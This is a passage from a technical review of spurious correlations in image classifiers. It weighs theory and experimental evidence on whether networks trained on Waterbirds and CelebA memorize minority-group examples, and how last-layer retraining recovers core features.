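The condition on $d$ appears to be too weak. With a million training examples, $\log n$ is only about 14, so 10,000 noise features should easily meet the condition. But if 100,000 of the examples belong to the minority and $\sigma_\epsilon$ is 1, the term $4k/s$ is 40, compared with 1 for using the core feature. The last step of the proof relies on a theorem by Puli and colleagues that requires far more noise features, at least a constant times $k \log(3n)$. Their theorem also requires the minority to make up less than a tenth of the training set,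 whereas Theorem 2.2 allows almost half. The third claim is therefore safest when the minority is small and the noise features greatly outnumber it.

The theorem concerns a linear model in a limit and does not describe training runs of ordinary length. The proof also assumes that the core and spurious features are noise-free, although the toy model allows both to be noisy. In a variant of the experiment with two spurious features, accuracy on new minority examples was near chance rather than near zero.

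### Memorizing with fewer parameters than training examples

Puli and colleagues had already studied almost the same model in 2023. Their core feature equals the label, their spurious feature is $B$ times the attribute, and each noise feature has variance 1. They proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature if the minority is small enough and both $B$ and the number of inputs $d$ are large enough. Its accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. On the minority training examples, the noise features contribute more to the prediction than the core and spurious features combined.

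The proof constructs noise weights by multiplying each minority example's noise vector by its label and adding up the results. With $k$ minority examples and $d$ noise features, these weights raise the margin of every minority example by about $d$, but change the margins of majority examples only by random amounts of about $\sqrt{kd}$. For 100 minority examples and 30,000 noise features, the minority margins rise by about 30,000, while the majority margins change by about 1,700. The model can therefore use noise to fit the minority without spoiling its predictions on the majority.

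The number of noise features has to be large compared with the number of minority examples, but not with the size of the whole training set. Puli and colleagues use this to prove that a linear model can fail in the same way with fewer parameters than training examples, if the minority is small enough. The model needs only enough capacity to memorize the minority examples, so it doesn't have to be overparameterized in the usual sense.

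They also demonstrated this in an experiment with 300 inputs, $B = 10$, and 1,000 training examples, about 100 of them in the minority. Training accuracy reached 100%, but after 50,000 passes through the data the model still scored below 40% on a test set in which 90% of the examples went against the training correlation. It correctly classified about 90% of new majority examples and about 30% of new minority examples. They report the same dependence on the spurious feature in neural networks and in models with a penalty on weight size.

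The simplified cost formula is wrong in this case. With 298 noise features, $s$ is about 298, so the formula gives a cost of about 1.35 for relying on the spurious feature and memorizing the minority, compared with 1 for using the core feature. One reason for the error may be that 1,000 noise vectors can't all be at right angles in 298 dimensions. The noise weights that fit the minority then disturb the majority's margins considerably, and a larger spurious weight restores those margins while adding little to the cost. The model may also still have been some way from the max-margin limit, since convergence to it is slow.

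Puli and colleagues blame the preference for large margins, which lets a model give the majority much larger margins than the minority as long as the smallest margin is at least 1. They prove that if there are fewer input dimensions than training examples, a linear classifier with the same positive margin on every example uses only the core feature. They also criticize the earlier analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues for showing when the spurious feature gets some weight but not when that weight is large enough to cause errors. In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, a classifier gives the spurious feature a positive weight and still has 100% test accuracy.

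### Noise or scale as the cause

In both the 2020 model and the newer ones, the classifier ends up using the spurious feature and memorizing the minority, but for different reasons. In the 2020 model, the core feature leaves many examples in every group unfitted, and the classifier relies on the spurious feature because it leaves fewer. In the model of Bayat and colleagues, the core feature fits every example. The classifier still relies on the spurious feature because it is larger, so the classifier learns it sooner and needs less weight to use it, and because memorizing the few exceptions takes little weight.

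The two causes lead to different predictions, which the cost formula makes explicit:

| | Noisy core feature, equal scales | Noise-free core feature, larger spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM when no noise features are available | Does poorly on the minority | Learns the core feature |
| Longer noise vectors, same training set | Minority error falls, from 58% to 42% in the earlier example | Minority error rises once memorizing is cheap enough |
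| More training data in the same proportions, noise length unchanged | Minority error hardly changes | The classifier moves to the core feature |

The last row follows because, in the noise-free model, the cost of memorizing grows with the number of minority examples while the cost of using the core feature stays at 1. In the noisy model, both costs grow with the training set, so their ratio stays about the same. Enlarging a dataset while keeping its group proportions fixed would be one way to tell the causes apart, at least if the network's features stayed the same.

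Wald, Yona and colleagues (2023), in their work on "malign overfitting", argue that fitting every training example fundamentally conflicts with learning a rule that ignores the spurious feature. Puli and colleagues group this theoretical result with the 2020 model. In both settings, the spurious feature still gives information about the label when the core feature is known. Even an ideal classifier for the training distribution would therefore use the spurious feature, which it would not do if the core feature were free of noise.

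Bombari and Mondelli (2024) analysed how random-features and neural tangent kernel models memorize spurious features. According to Bayat and colleagues, this theory separates the model's stability with respect to individual training examples from its alignment with the spurious pattern. In the toy model, stability corresponds to the noise that lets a model fit one example alone, and alignment corresponds to the scaled feature that all examples share.

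The 2020 experiments on Waterbirds fit the noisy model better in one respect. Under ERM, worst-group error was about 44% even in models too small to fit all the training pictures. If the bird had been a noise-free feature for those models, they should have started using it after fitting the majority, because they could not memorize all of the exceptions. But the small models used only a few random combinations of a pretrained network's features, so a bird that is obvious to a person can still be a noisy feature for them. Training all of a network's layers may remove some of that noise.

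## What shows that trained networks have memorized their minority examples?

A ResNet-50 has no separate noise weights from which to measure memorization, so researchers have to infer it from how the network behaves. They have compared training accuracy with test accuracy, blurred the training pictures, removed parts of the network, and retrained it without particular pictures. Retraining gives the strongest evidence, because it follows the formal definition of a memorized example, and comparing accuracies gives the weakest.

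### The gap between training and test accuracy

When a network classifies every training picture correctly, the gap between its training and test accuracy equals its test error, so the gap can't be used to identify what caused that error. Researchers still often cite such gaps first as a sign of memorization. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, for example, found a 40-point gap for waterbirds on land.

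Any small group would also show some gap between training and test accuracy. Fifty-six pictures cover only a few of the ways a gull can look in front of a forest, so whatever a network learns from them will fit them better than it fits new pictures.

The gap is more informative for a network that has not fitted everything. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, report both accuracies for each group of Waterbirds. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned with ERM:

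| Group | Training pictures | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.34% | 96.98% | 0.36 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 47.83% | 35.68% | 12.15 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.64% | 56.98% | 12.66 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 97.63% | 96.26% | 1.37 |

The gap between training and test error is much wider in the minority groups, as the memorization account predicts. But this network got 52% of the landbirds on water wrong in training, so it had not memorized most of them. Its test error on that group was about 64%. Memorization that doesn't help on test examples can explain the 12-point difference, but not the 52% error in training. The network probably fitted this group poorly because You and colleagues kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and that version need not have fitted the training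 set.

The network is also unusual. It did worst on landbirds on water, whereas the networks of Sagawa and colleagues did worst on waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy of 35.68% is far below the 64.0% that You and colleagues report for ERM elsewhere in the same paper.

### Blurring the training pictures

If a network has fitted a picture through fine details, destroying those details should change its prediction. Kumar (2026) tested this in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM until it converged, blurring every training picture, and recording whether the predicted label changed. The blur was about a tenth as wide as the picture, which removed fine detail but kept colours and coarse shapes.

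The label changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but in the majority groups for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar concludes that the network classifies most majority pictures by a shared rule and fits the minority through more fragile arrangements specific to single pictures.

This result could also occur without any memorization. The blur damages a bird's beak and feathers far more than it damages an expanse of water, so it removes much of the core feature and leaves the spurious feature mostly intact. Suppose a network uses the background by default but can also recognize many birds in any setting. It would classify a gull in a forest correctly by its shape and plumage, then switch to "landbird" once the blur had removed them.

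Blurring test pictures would help to tell the two readings apart. The network can't have memorized these pictures, so if it relies on memorized details, blurring should change its predictions less often on the minority test pictures it gets right than on the minority training pictures. If the predictions change equally often, the blur test is probably measuring reliance on the bird's finer features.

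Kumar also used the flips to rebalance the training data. He split each class into pictures that flipped and pictures that did not, then retrained the network, drawing equally often from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups. The accuracies of the four groups, weighted by their size in the test set, match the overall accuracies he reports.

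But the improvement is weak evidence that the network had memorized the flipped pictures. Only 169 of the 462 flipped pictures belonged to a minority group. Almost all the improvement was in waterbirds on land, while accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%. The sampling explains much of this difference. The flip rates imply that waterbirds on land went from 1.2% of the training draws to about 13%, and landbirds on water from 3.8% to about 9%. The procedure also raised the total share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%, and Kumar did not compare it with balancing the two classes alone. He presents the work as a single observation on one dataset with one random seed, and he had not tried other strengths of blur.

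### Removing parts of the network

Some researchers have looked for memorization inside the network. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, each layer consists of filters, called channels, that each respond to a pattern wherever it appears in the picture. If a few channels hold the details of one training picture, removing them should change the prediction for that picture and leave most other predictions unchanged.

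Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, tested this on CelebA with a search that Maini and colleagues had developed in 2023 to study label noise. The search starts from one picture $x_i$ and a random batch $\mathcal{B}$ of other pictures, and looks at the difference between their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x_i), y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}} \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)$$

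It removes the channel with the largest gradient of this difference. Removing that channel should harm the prediction for $x_i$ with little effect on predictions for the batch. It repeats this until the prediction for $x_i$ changes.

Nanfack and Belilovsky ran the search on 100 training pictures of blond men and 100 from the other groups. They had to remove considerably fewer channels to flip the predictions for blond men than for the other groups. Removing the channels tied to blond men also reduced worst-group training accuracy less than removing those tied to other pictures. Maini and colleagues had treated both patterns as signs of memorization.

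Both results could also arise because the network's predictions are less confident for blond men. A small change can flip a prediction close to the decision boundary, whether or not the network has memorized the picture. If the search removes fewer channels for blond men, we would also expect it to do less damage to the network's other predictions.

The researchers acknowledged that these results did not connect memorization to poor test accuracy, so they also measured how each removal affected accuracy on new pictures. Removing the channels tied to one blond man raised worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases. This is harder to explain by uncertainty alone, since the removals had pushed at least one blond man towards "non-blond". It suggests that some channels that help the network fit a particular blond man make it worse at recognizing others.

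However, all 100 removals were from one network and may have involved many of the same channels, so the 75% does not come from independent trials. A removal also counts as an improvement if the network then classifies just one more of the 180 blond men in the test set correctly. Nanfack and Belilovsky report this test only for channels tied to blond men. Removing the same number of random channels, or channels tied to non-blond men, would show how often worst-group accuracy rises for reasons unrelated to memorization.

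#### Zeroing the largest channels

You and colleagues ranked all the channels in their Waterbirds network, rather than searching for the channels tied to one picture. They ranked them either by the size of their weights or by the size of the loss gradient for a given group, then set the top one, two or three to zero. Zeroing the two channels with the largest gradients changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 points on a minority group, but by at most 2.15 points on the majority groups. They infer that a few "critical neurons" memorize the minority examples.

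The paper is unclear about which pictures these figures describe. In their results, You and colleagues state that they measured accuracy on the training set, but their methods section states that every accuracy comes from the test set. The starting accuracies suggest the training set, because 47.83% is 88 of the 184 training landbirds on water and 69.64% is 39 of the 56 training waterbirds on land. No whole number of test pictures in those groups gives either figure.

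The larger problem is that this network misclassified 96 of the 184 landbirds on water before any channel was zeroed. A change of 11.96 points corresponds to 22 of those pictures. When a network classifies a group at close to chance, many of its predictions presumably lie near the decision boundary, so almost any damage to the network would flip some of them.

Their CelebA results are open to the same objection. Zeroing the channel with the highest rank changed training accuracy by 10.24 points for blond men, 4.85 for blond women, 2.64 for non-blond women and 0.26 for non-blond men. *The Silent Majority*, a set of slides on the same work by You, Dai and colleagues, lists the network's accuracy on these groups, in the same order, as 36.99%, 85.88%, 97.78% and 99.86%. The less accurate the network was on a group, the more its accuracy on that group changed. Blond women are not a minority group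 in the usual sense, but accuracy on them changed nearly twice as much as on non-blond women, which fits an explanation based on uncertain predictions.

The supplement to You et al. provides better evidence. They zeroed the channels with the largest weights and measured the change on both training and test pictures. Ranking channels by weight size doesn't depend on any group's pictures, so it can't favour channels that happen to matter for the training minority.

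| Channels set to zero | Landbird on water, training | Landbird on water, test | Waterbird on land, training | Waterbird on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

For waterbirds on land, zeroing three channels changed accuracy by over ten percentage points on the training pictures and by almost nothing on new ones. We would expect this difference if the channels contained details of the training pictures. If zeroing them had only changed uncertain predictions, it should have changed those for new pictures as well.

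For landbirds on water, the difference between the training and test pictures shrinks as more channels are removed, and with three removed, accuracy changes slightly more on the test pictures. The network had mostly failed to fit this group, so its training accuracy had less room to fall. The evidence for memorization therefore comes mainly from the 56 waterbirds on land, where 10.72 points is about six pictures. You et al. also define the change as the absolute difference in overall accuracy, so a small change on the test set could hide many predictions that became right and about as many that became wrong.

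### Retraining and self-influence

The most direct way to test whether a network has memorized a picture is to retrain the network without the picture and measure the picture's self-influence. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so most studies estimate self-influence from a network they have already trained.

The standard estimate uses an influence function. For a training example $z_i$ with loss $\ell$, it is

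$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{self}}(z_i) = \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$ describes how the loss on example $z_i$ changes with the network's weights $\theta$. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. An example has high self-influence if its gradient points in a direction that has little effect on the loss of most other examples. For a ResNet-50, $H$ would have about 600 trillion entries, so no one computes it in full.

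TRAK, a method that Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the problem smaller. It treats the trained network's output as a linear function of small changes to the weights, so that each training example's gradient acts as its list of features. It multiplies these lists by a random matrix to shorten them from millions of numbers to perhaps a few thousand. This leaves a logistic regression, where a simple formula approximates the effect of leaving out one example:

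$$\tau_i \approx \phi_i^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the shortened gradient, $\Phi$ contains the shortened gradients of all training examples, and $p_i$ is the network's probability for the correct label. TRAK combines results from several trained networks or several saved stages of training. The same calculation for pairs of examples gives a matrix of influences, with the self-influence scores on its diagonal.

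Bayat and colleagues used TRAK to measure the self-influence of images in the Waterbirds training set. Under ERM, minority-group images had higher self-influence than majority-group images. Group DRO lowered the scores somewhat, mainly for waterbirds on land.

Part of this difference would appear even in a model that memorized nothing. A linear regression whose only input is which of the four groups a picture belongs to can't memorize any picture, because it has to give the same output for every picture in a group. For this model, the first part of the TRAK formula, without the factor $1 - p_i$, is one divided by the size of the group. That is 0.018 for a waterbird on land and 0.0003 for a landbird on land, a ratio of 62. Belonging to a small group therefore raises self-influence by itself, so memorization has to be judged by how large the scores are. A 40-point gap implies that true leave-one-out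 scores average about 0.4, which is far more than 0.018. But Bayat and colleagues present their scores as plotted distributions, and TRAK normally measures changes in log-odds, so its scores are not directly comparable with either figure.

#### Does high self-influence pick out the minority?

Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) obtained a less favourable result in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*. They tested whether self-influence, which researchers already use to find mislabelled examples, could also find minority examples without group labels. On Waterbirds and three other image datasets, they selected the training examples with the highest self-influence, taking as many as there were minority examples in the data. In most cases, fewer than 25% of the selected examples belonged to the minority.

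This does not contradict Bayat and colleagues, because the majority is so much larger. Waterbirds has 240 minority pictures. If 25% of the 240 highest-scoring pictures came from the minority, those 60 pictures would be a quarter of the minority, while the other 180 would be only 4% of the majority. A minority picture would then be about six times as likely as a majority picture to have a very high score, but most very high scores would still belong to the majority.

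The result does show that many minority pictures have unremarkable scores. Jung and colleagues explain that a seagull in a desert still looks like a seagull, so the other seagulls in the training set help the network classify it. Such a picture conflicts with only some of what the network has learned, unlike a mislabelled one. In support of this, they found on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 that self-influence identified the minority well early in training, but less and less well as the network learned features relevant to the task. If the network had simply memorized the minority, we would expect self-influence to identify it better over time, because memorization increases during training. However, their estimates use only the network's last layer, so they could miss memorization in earlier layers.

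#### Evidence from privacy attacks

A privacy attack comes closer to real retraining. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a network's output probabilities to try to infer whether a particular picture was in its training set. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, measured how well this works for each group. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they trained 32 extra networks, each on a random half of the data, so about half of the networks were trained on any given picture. They then checked whether the attacked network's confidence in the picture was closer to that of the networks trained on it or that of the others.

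The attack succeeds only if training on a picture changes the network's confidence in it, so it measures something close to self-influence. At a false alarm rate of about 3%, the most vulnerable minority group in Waterbirds was about ten times as vulnerable as the majority. The most and least vulnerable groups also differed by a factor of about ten in CelebA, and by about four in the text datasets MultiNLI and CivilComments. The target networks had not strongly overfitted, so the difference does not depend on training a network until it fits every example.

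The exception was FMoW, a dataset of satellite images in 62 classes, where all groups were about equally easy to attack. When the researchers merged the classes into 16 and then 4, most groups became harder to attack, but one minority group stayed as easy to attack as before. This suggests that the minority stands out when the task is simple enough for the model to learn the majority with little memorization.

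These results are the best evidence that networks memorize minority pictures more than majority ones, because they cover several datasets and come from networks that were actually trained with or without each picture. But they don't show that memorization lowers accuracy. Zhang, Pang and Mauw report that methods designed to improve worst-group accuracy did so without reducing either memorization or exposure to the attack. Bayat and colleagues, using a different measure, found lower self-influence in the minority after training with group DRO. The disagreement matters because if a network classifies new minority pictures better while memorizing its minority just as much, something other than memorization must have caused part of its earlier failure.

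### Other explanations for the same evidence

Small sample size is the simplest alternative explanation. A network might fail to learn what waterbirds on land look like because 56 pictures are too few. It would then have a large gap between training and test accuracy, and each picture would have high self-influence because it supplies much of the network's information about the group. The spurious feature would play no role. This explanation is less convincing for Waterbirds because the training set also contains 1,057 waterbirds on water. A network that had learned to recognize waterbirds from those pictures would not need to learn the ones on land separately. For blond men, there are likewise 22,880 blond women to learn from. Small samples can be a full explanation only if the network fails to transfer what it has learned from one group to the other, and the memorization account is meant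 to explain that failure.

The evidence for class imbalance is stronger. Waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training set and blond people 15% of CelebA's, so training favours the other class in doubtful cases. Nanfack and Belilovsky list results for several remedies from the benchmark of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, all chosen without group labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 57.6% with ERM, 70.0% with resampling to balance the classes, and 71.9% with class reweighting. On CelebA, resampling gave 74.1% and reweighting 69.6%, compared with 69.1% for ERM, but the uncertainty of 4.7 points is almost as large as the biggest difference.

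The ERM result on CelebA is 28 points higher than the 41.1% that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found after long training with standard settings. The benchmark's training settings were tuned for the best accuracy on the worst class, so much of the failure on blond men can disappear without any information about gender.

Kumar's ERM network got only 77.8% of new landbirds on water right, compared with 99.7% of landbirds on land. Class imbalance does not explain this gap, because landbirds are the larger class and a bias towards that class should help them. The two groups have the same label and differ only in background, so the background must be responsible for most of the gap.

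Mislabelled pictures would produce nearly all the same signs as memorized minority pictures. A network can fit mislabelled pictures only by memorizing them, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that they often have high self-influence. Even a low error rate in a large group can put many mislabelled pictures into a small one. If annotators had wrongly marked 0.5% of CelebA's non-blond men as blond, those errors would account for about 330 of the 1,387 "blond men" in the training set.

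Some of the vision-language models that Sarridis and colleagues tested classified at least 87% of CelebA's blond men correctly without training on its labels. Unless those models share the annotators' mistakes, no more than about 13% of the test labels in this group can be wrong. If the training labels have a similar error rate, an ERM network that gets almost 60% of blond men wrong must have another problem besides label noise.

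On Waterbirds, label noise is an even weaker explanation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues labeled each bird by its species and then chose the background, so species errors should be about as common among waterbirds on water as among waterbirds on land. Such errors can't explain why a network does so much better on one group than on the other.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

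Because Waterbirds images are composites, researchers could remove the spurious correlation and leave everything else unchanged. They would keep the labels, the class sizes and the 56 waterbirds on land. They would also keep about 185 landbirds on land, so that the same proportion of each class had a land background. They would put all the other birds on a third kind of scene, such as city streets, which would be equally uninformative about the bird's class.

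In this dataset, waterbirds on land would still be a small group in the rarer class, with the same labelling errors. If any of those properties causes the gap between training and test accuracy, the gap should stay about the same size. If the memorization account is right, it should shrink, because the network could no longer classify most of the training set by background and would have to learn about birds.

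That experiment would show whether the failure depends on the spurious feature, but not whether memorization is involved. To test for memorization, researchers would need to measure how training on each minority picture affects predictions for the others. If a network has memorized a picture, as in the linear models, training without it should change the prediction for that picture and hardly any other. If the network is instead learning a real but unreliable rule from too few pictures, removing one gull in a forest from the training set should also make it less accurate on other waterbirds on land.

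The influence matrix from TRAK already contains estimates of both effects, although Bayat and colleagues present only the diagonal for Waterbirds. Retraining would give more reliable estimates. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, so it should be feasible to fine-tune a few thousand networks on random subsets, as Feldman and Zhang did for much larger datasets. Researchers could then paste each of the 56 training birds onto a new land background. If the networks still classified these birds correctly but failed on other waterbirds on land, they would have memorized the individual birds. If they failed on both, they would probably have memorized details of the original backgrounds or of how each bird fit with its background.

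## Do networks that memorize the minority still learn the core features?

A network that makes little use of the core feature may still have learned it. The feature may be present in the network's representation, which is the list of numbers that all layers except the last compute from a picture. The last layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers and may give the core feature too little weight. According to the memorization account, by contrast, the network memorizes its minority examples instead of learning the core feature.

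In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues froze the network that supplied the features, so memorization could have affected only the final classifier. When all the layers train together, memorization could also harm the representation. Researchers have tested for this by replacing the last layer.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first trained a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on the usual unbalanced data. They then discarded its last layer and froze the rest, which turns each picture $x$ into 2,048 numbers, $e(x)$. Finally, they fitted a new linear classifier to a small set $\hat{D}$ in which all groups are equally large:

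$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_{(x,y)\in\hat{D}} \log\left(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot e(x)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero, which helps when there are more features than pictures.

The pictures in $\hat{D}$ came from the validation set, so the network had not trained on them. The researchers kept every picture in the smallest group and drew the same number from each of the other groups. They repeated this ten times and averaged the resulting weights. On Waterbirds, a balanced set contained about 500 pictures. On CelebA, where fewer than 1% of the validation pictures show blond men, a balanced set contained less than 4% of the validation set.

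Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both. Group DRO, which trains the whole network, reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

A new last layer can only use information already in the representation, so the network that got fewer than half of the blond men right must have represented hair colour well enough to classify most of them correctly. The balanced pictures alone could not have taught the network this. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all layers from random weights on the same kind of balanced set, worst-group accuracy was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA.

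They also tested the original last layer on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on a standard version of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary pictures but 93.7% on the grey ones, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. So even the original last layer gives the bird enough weight to classify it when there is no misleading background.

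A year earlier, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, had asked whether large models must do badly on small groups. They tried two corrections after ordinary training. One retrained the last layer, for example on data from which they had discarded much of the majority. The other kept the whole network and changed the threshold for its output $f(x)$, so that it predicts "waterbird" if

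$$f(x) > t_{a(x)}$$

where $t_{a(x)}$ depends on the spurious attribute. Changing the threshold can only work if waterbirds on land already tend to score higher than landbirds on land, even though most scores in both groups may fall on the "landbird" side. Menon and colleagues found that outputs were shifted consistently between groups, and that with such corrections larger models could have better worst-group accuracy. The drawback is that the threshold rule needs to know the background of every new picture.

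Kirichenko and colleagues later found that, on Waterbirds, the output for a whole picture was roughly the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This may explain the shift, because a land background would then lower every bird's score by a similar amount, and a lower threshold for land pictures would cancel this out.

### Do the features get worse with long training?

If memorization damaged the representation, training longer or with less regularization should make the core feature harder to recover. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effects of both by retraining the last layer of many networks on balanced held-out data in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022).

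They first compared training objectives. On Waterbirds, ERM reached 68.8% worst-group accuracy, while group DRO with early stopping reached 90.6%. After last-layer retraining, ERM reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across all six image and text datasets, no specialized method beat ERM by more than one or two points after last-layer retraining. The advantage of group DRO therefore came mainly from a better last layer.

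Networks trained with reweighting lost worst-group accuracy on several datasets as training went on, much as in the 2020 experiments. After the last layer was retrained, the networks from late in training did about as well as those stopped early. Most of the late networks trained with group DRO also did poorly until the last layer was retrained, and then improved a great deal. The networks had kept the information about the core feature, even though the original last layer no longer used it well.

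Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about five points below the best setting, but the highest after retraining.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence that overfitting the minority need not ruin a network's representation, in this case under class balancing. A network trained on CelebA with extra weight on blond faces in the loss had very poor worst-group accuracy, which earlier work had attributed to overfitting the few blond men. Retraining only the last layer on class-balanced held-out data raised that accuracy to the level of the best class-balanced network, within the variation between runs.

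The choice of architecture and pretraining did affect the quality of the core features. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and those with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. The best, a large ConvNeXt pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after ERM and last-layer retraining. Better core features may also explain the gains that Pham and colleagues saw on Waterbirds with larger pretrained networks.

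### Why new pictures work better than training pictures

The retraining data in these experiments were new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer on balanced subsets of the training set, and compared a network trained on all the data with one trained without the minority groups. The second network had therefore never seen the minority pictures used to retrain its last layer.

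| Network trained with ERM on | Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | None (original last layer) | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| All groups | Balanced training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Majority groups only | Balanced training data | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| All groups | Balanced held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

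All figures are worst-group test accuracy. The second and third rows use the same kind of balanced training data, yet on CelebA the network initially trained without blond men did eight points better. A larger retraining set can't explain this gap. It also can't explain why held-out data works better on CelebA, because the training set contains more blond men than the validation set. On Waterbirds, a balanced training subset has only 224 pictures, so its size could explain why it does slightly worse than held-out data.

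A likely reason is that fitting a picture changes its representation. For example, a network might learn to recognize one blond man by the pattern of his shirt. The representation of that picture then contains a signal for "blond" that is unrelated to his hair. If many of the retraining pictures contain such signals, the new last layer can rely on them instead of on hair colour, and it will fail on new pictures, which don't contain them.

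Plots of the Waterbirds representations support this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues projected the features onto two main directions and found that minority pictures used in training were distributed differently from minority test pictures, while minority pictures the network had not seen matched the test distribution. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) includes a similar plot, where minority pictures looked better separated from the majority if they were new to the network. Two-dimensional plots can misrepresent distances between points, so the accuracies on CelebA are stronger evidence.

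Hill and colleagues tested for neural collapse, a related effect in which all training examples of a class end up with nearly the same representation. They didn't find it on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The spread of features within each class was of a similar order of magnitude for training and held-out data. But their measure averages over all examples, so a change limited to the few minority pictures could easily go unnoticed.

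The table also shows that, on three datasets, the full network learned something from its minority examples that carried over to new ones. If it had only memorized them, removing them from training should hardly have affected its accuracy on new minority examples. But with the original last layer, the network trained on majority groups alone had a worst-group accuracy of only 31.9% on Waterbirds, 21.7% on CelebA and 8.4% on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, removing the minority examples made almost no difference (66.0% compared with 65.9%), as pure memorization would predict.

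### What comes from pretraining

ImageNet contains many birds, so a network pretrained on it can represent birds before any training on Waterbirds. To find out how much this matters, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to the features of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. They also trained the same architecture on each dataset from random weights.

| Training before the new last layer | Waterbirds, original last layer | Waterbirds, new last layer | CelebA, original last layer | CelebA, new last layer |
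|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the 92.9% could be reached without any training on the dataset. For the large ConvNeXt, Izmailov and colleagues found 94.0% before fine-tuning and 94.3% after it. They concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features. These results show that fine-tuning preserves the bird features, but they provide little evidence about whether a network would learn them from data with a spurious correlation.

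CelebA is a better test of whether networks learn core features from skewed data. ImageNet features alone gave 73.1% worst-group accuracy, and ordinary ERM training on the skewed data improved the features enough to raise this to 88.3%. A network trained from random weights reached 85.0%, so it must have learned most of what it needed about blond hair from CelebA itself. With its original last layer, that network's worst-group accuracy was only 39.8%.

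On Waterbirds, the network trained from random weights represented birds poorly, and even with a new last layer its worst-group accuracy was barely above chance. Memorization could be the cause, since this network was able to memorize the exceptions and started with no bird features. But Kirichenko and colleagues point to the small training set, and 4,795 pictures may be too few to learn about birds even without a spurious correlation. Training the same network from random weights on a set of the same size with balanced backgrounds would help separate the two explanations.

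### When the core feature is weak or missing

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from random weights on artificial pictures. In one set, the top half of each picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half shows a car or a truck. The vehicle determines the label, but the digit is easier to learn and usually matches the label. Other sets replace the vehicle with a second digit or an item of clothing. The researchers trained each network for 500 passes through the data, then fitted a new last layer on a balanced set of pictures.

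When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, the new last layer was almost as accurate as a network trained without the misleading digit. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the memorization account, because the network could have memorized the 1% of exceptions but evidently learned the core feature.

When the digit always agreed with the label, the original network got 0% of the worst group right. With a new last layer, it could still tell the items of clothing apart, but that alone doesn't prove it had learned about clothing, because features for one kind of shape can help with another. A network trained only on the digits reached 92.1% on the same task after the same retraining. The network trained on whole pictures did no better than this control on clothing and vehicles. It did clearly better only on the second digit, at 99% compared with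 about 92%.

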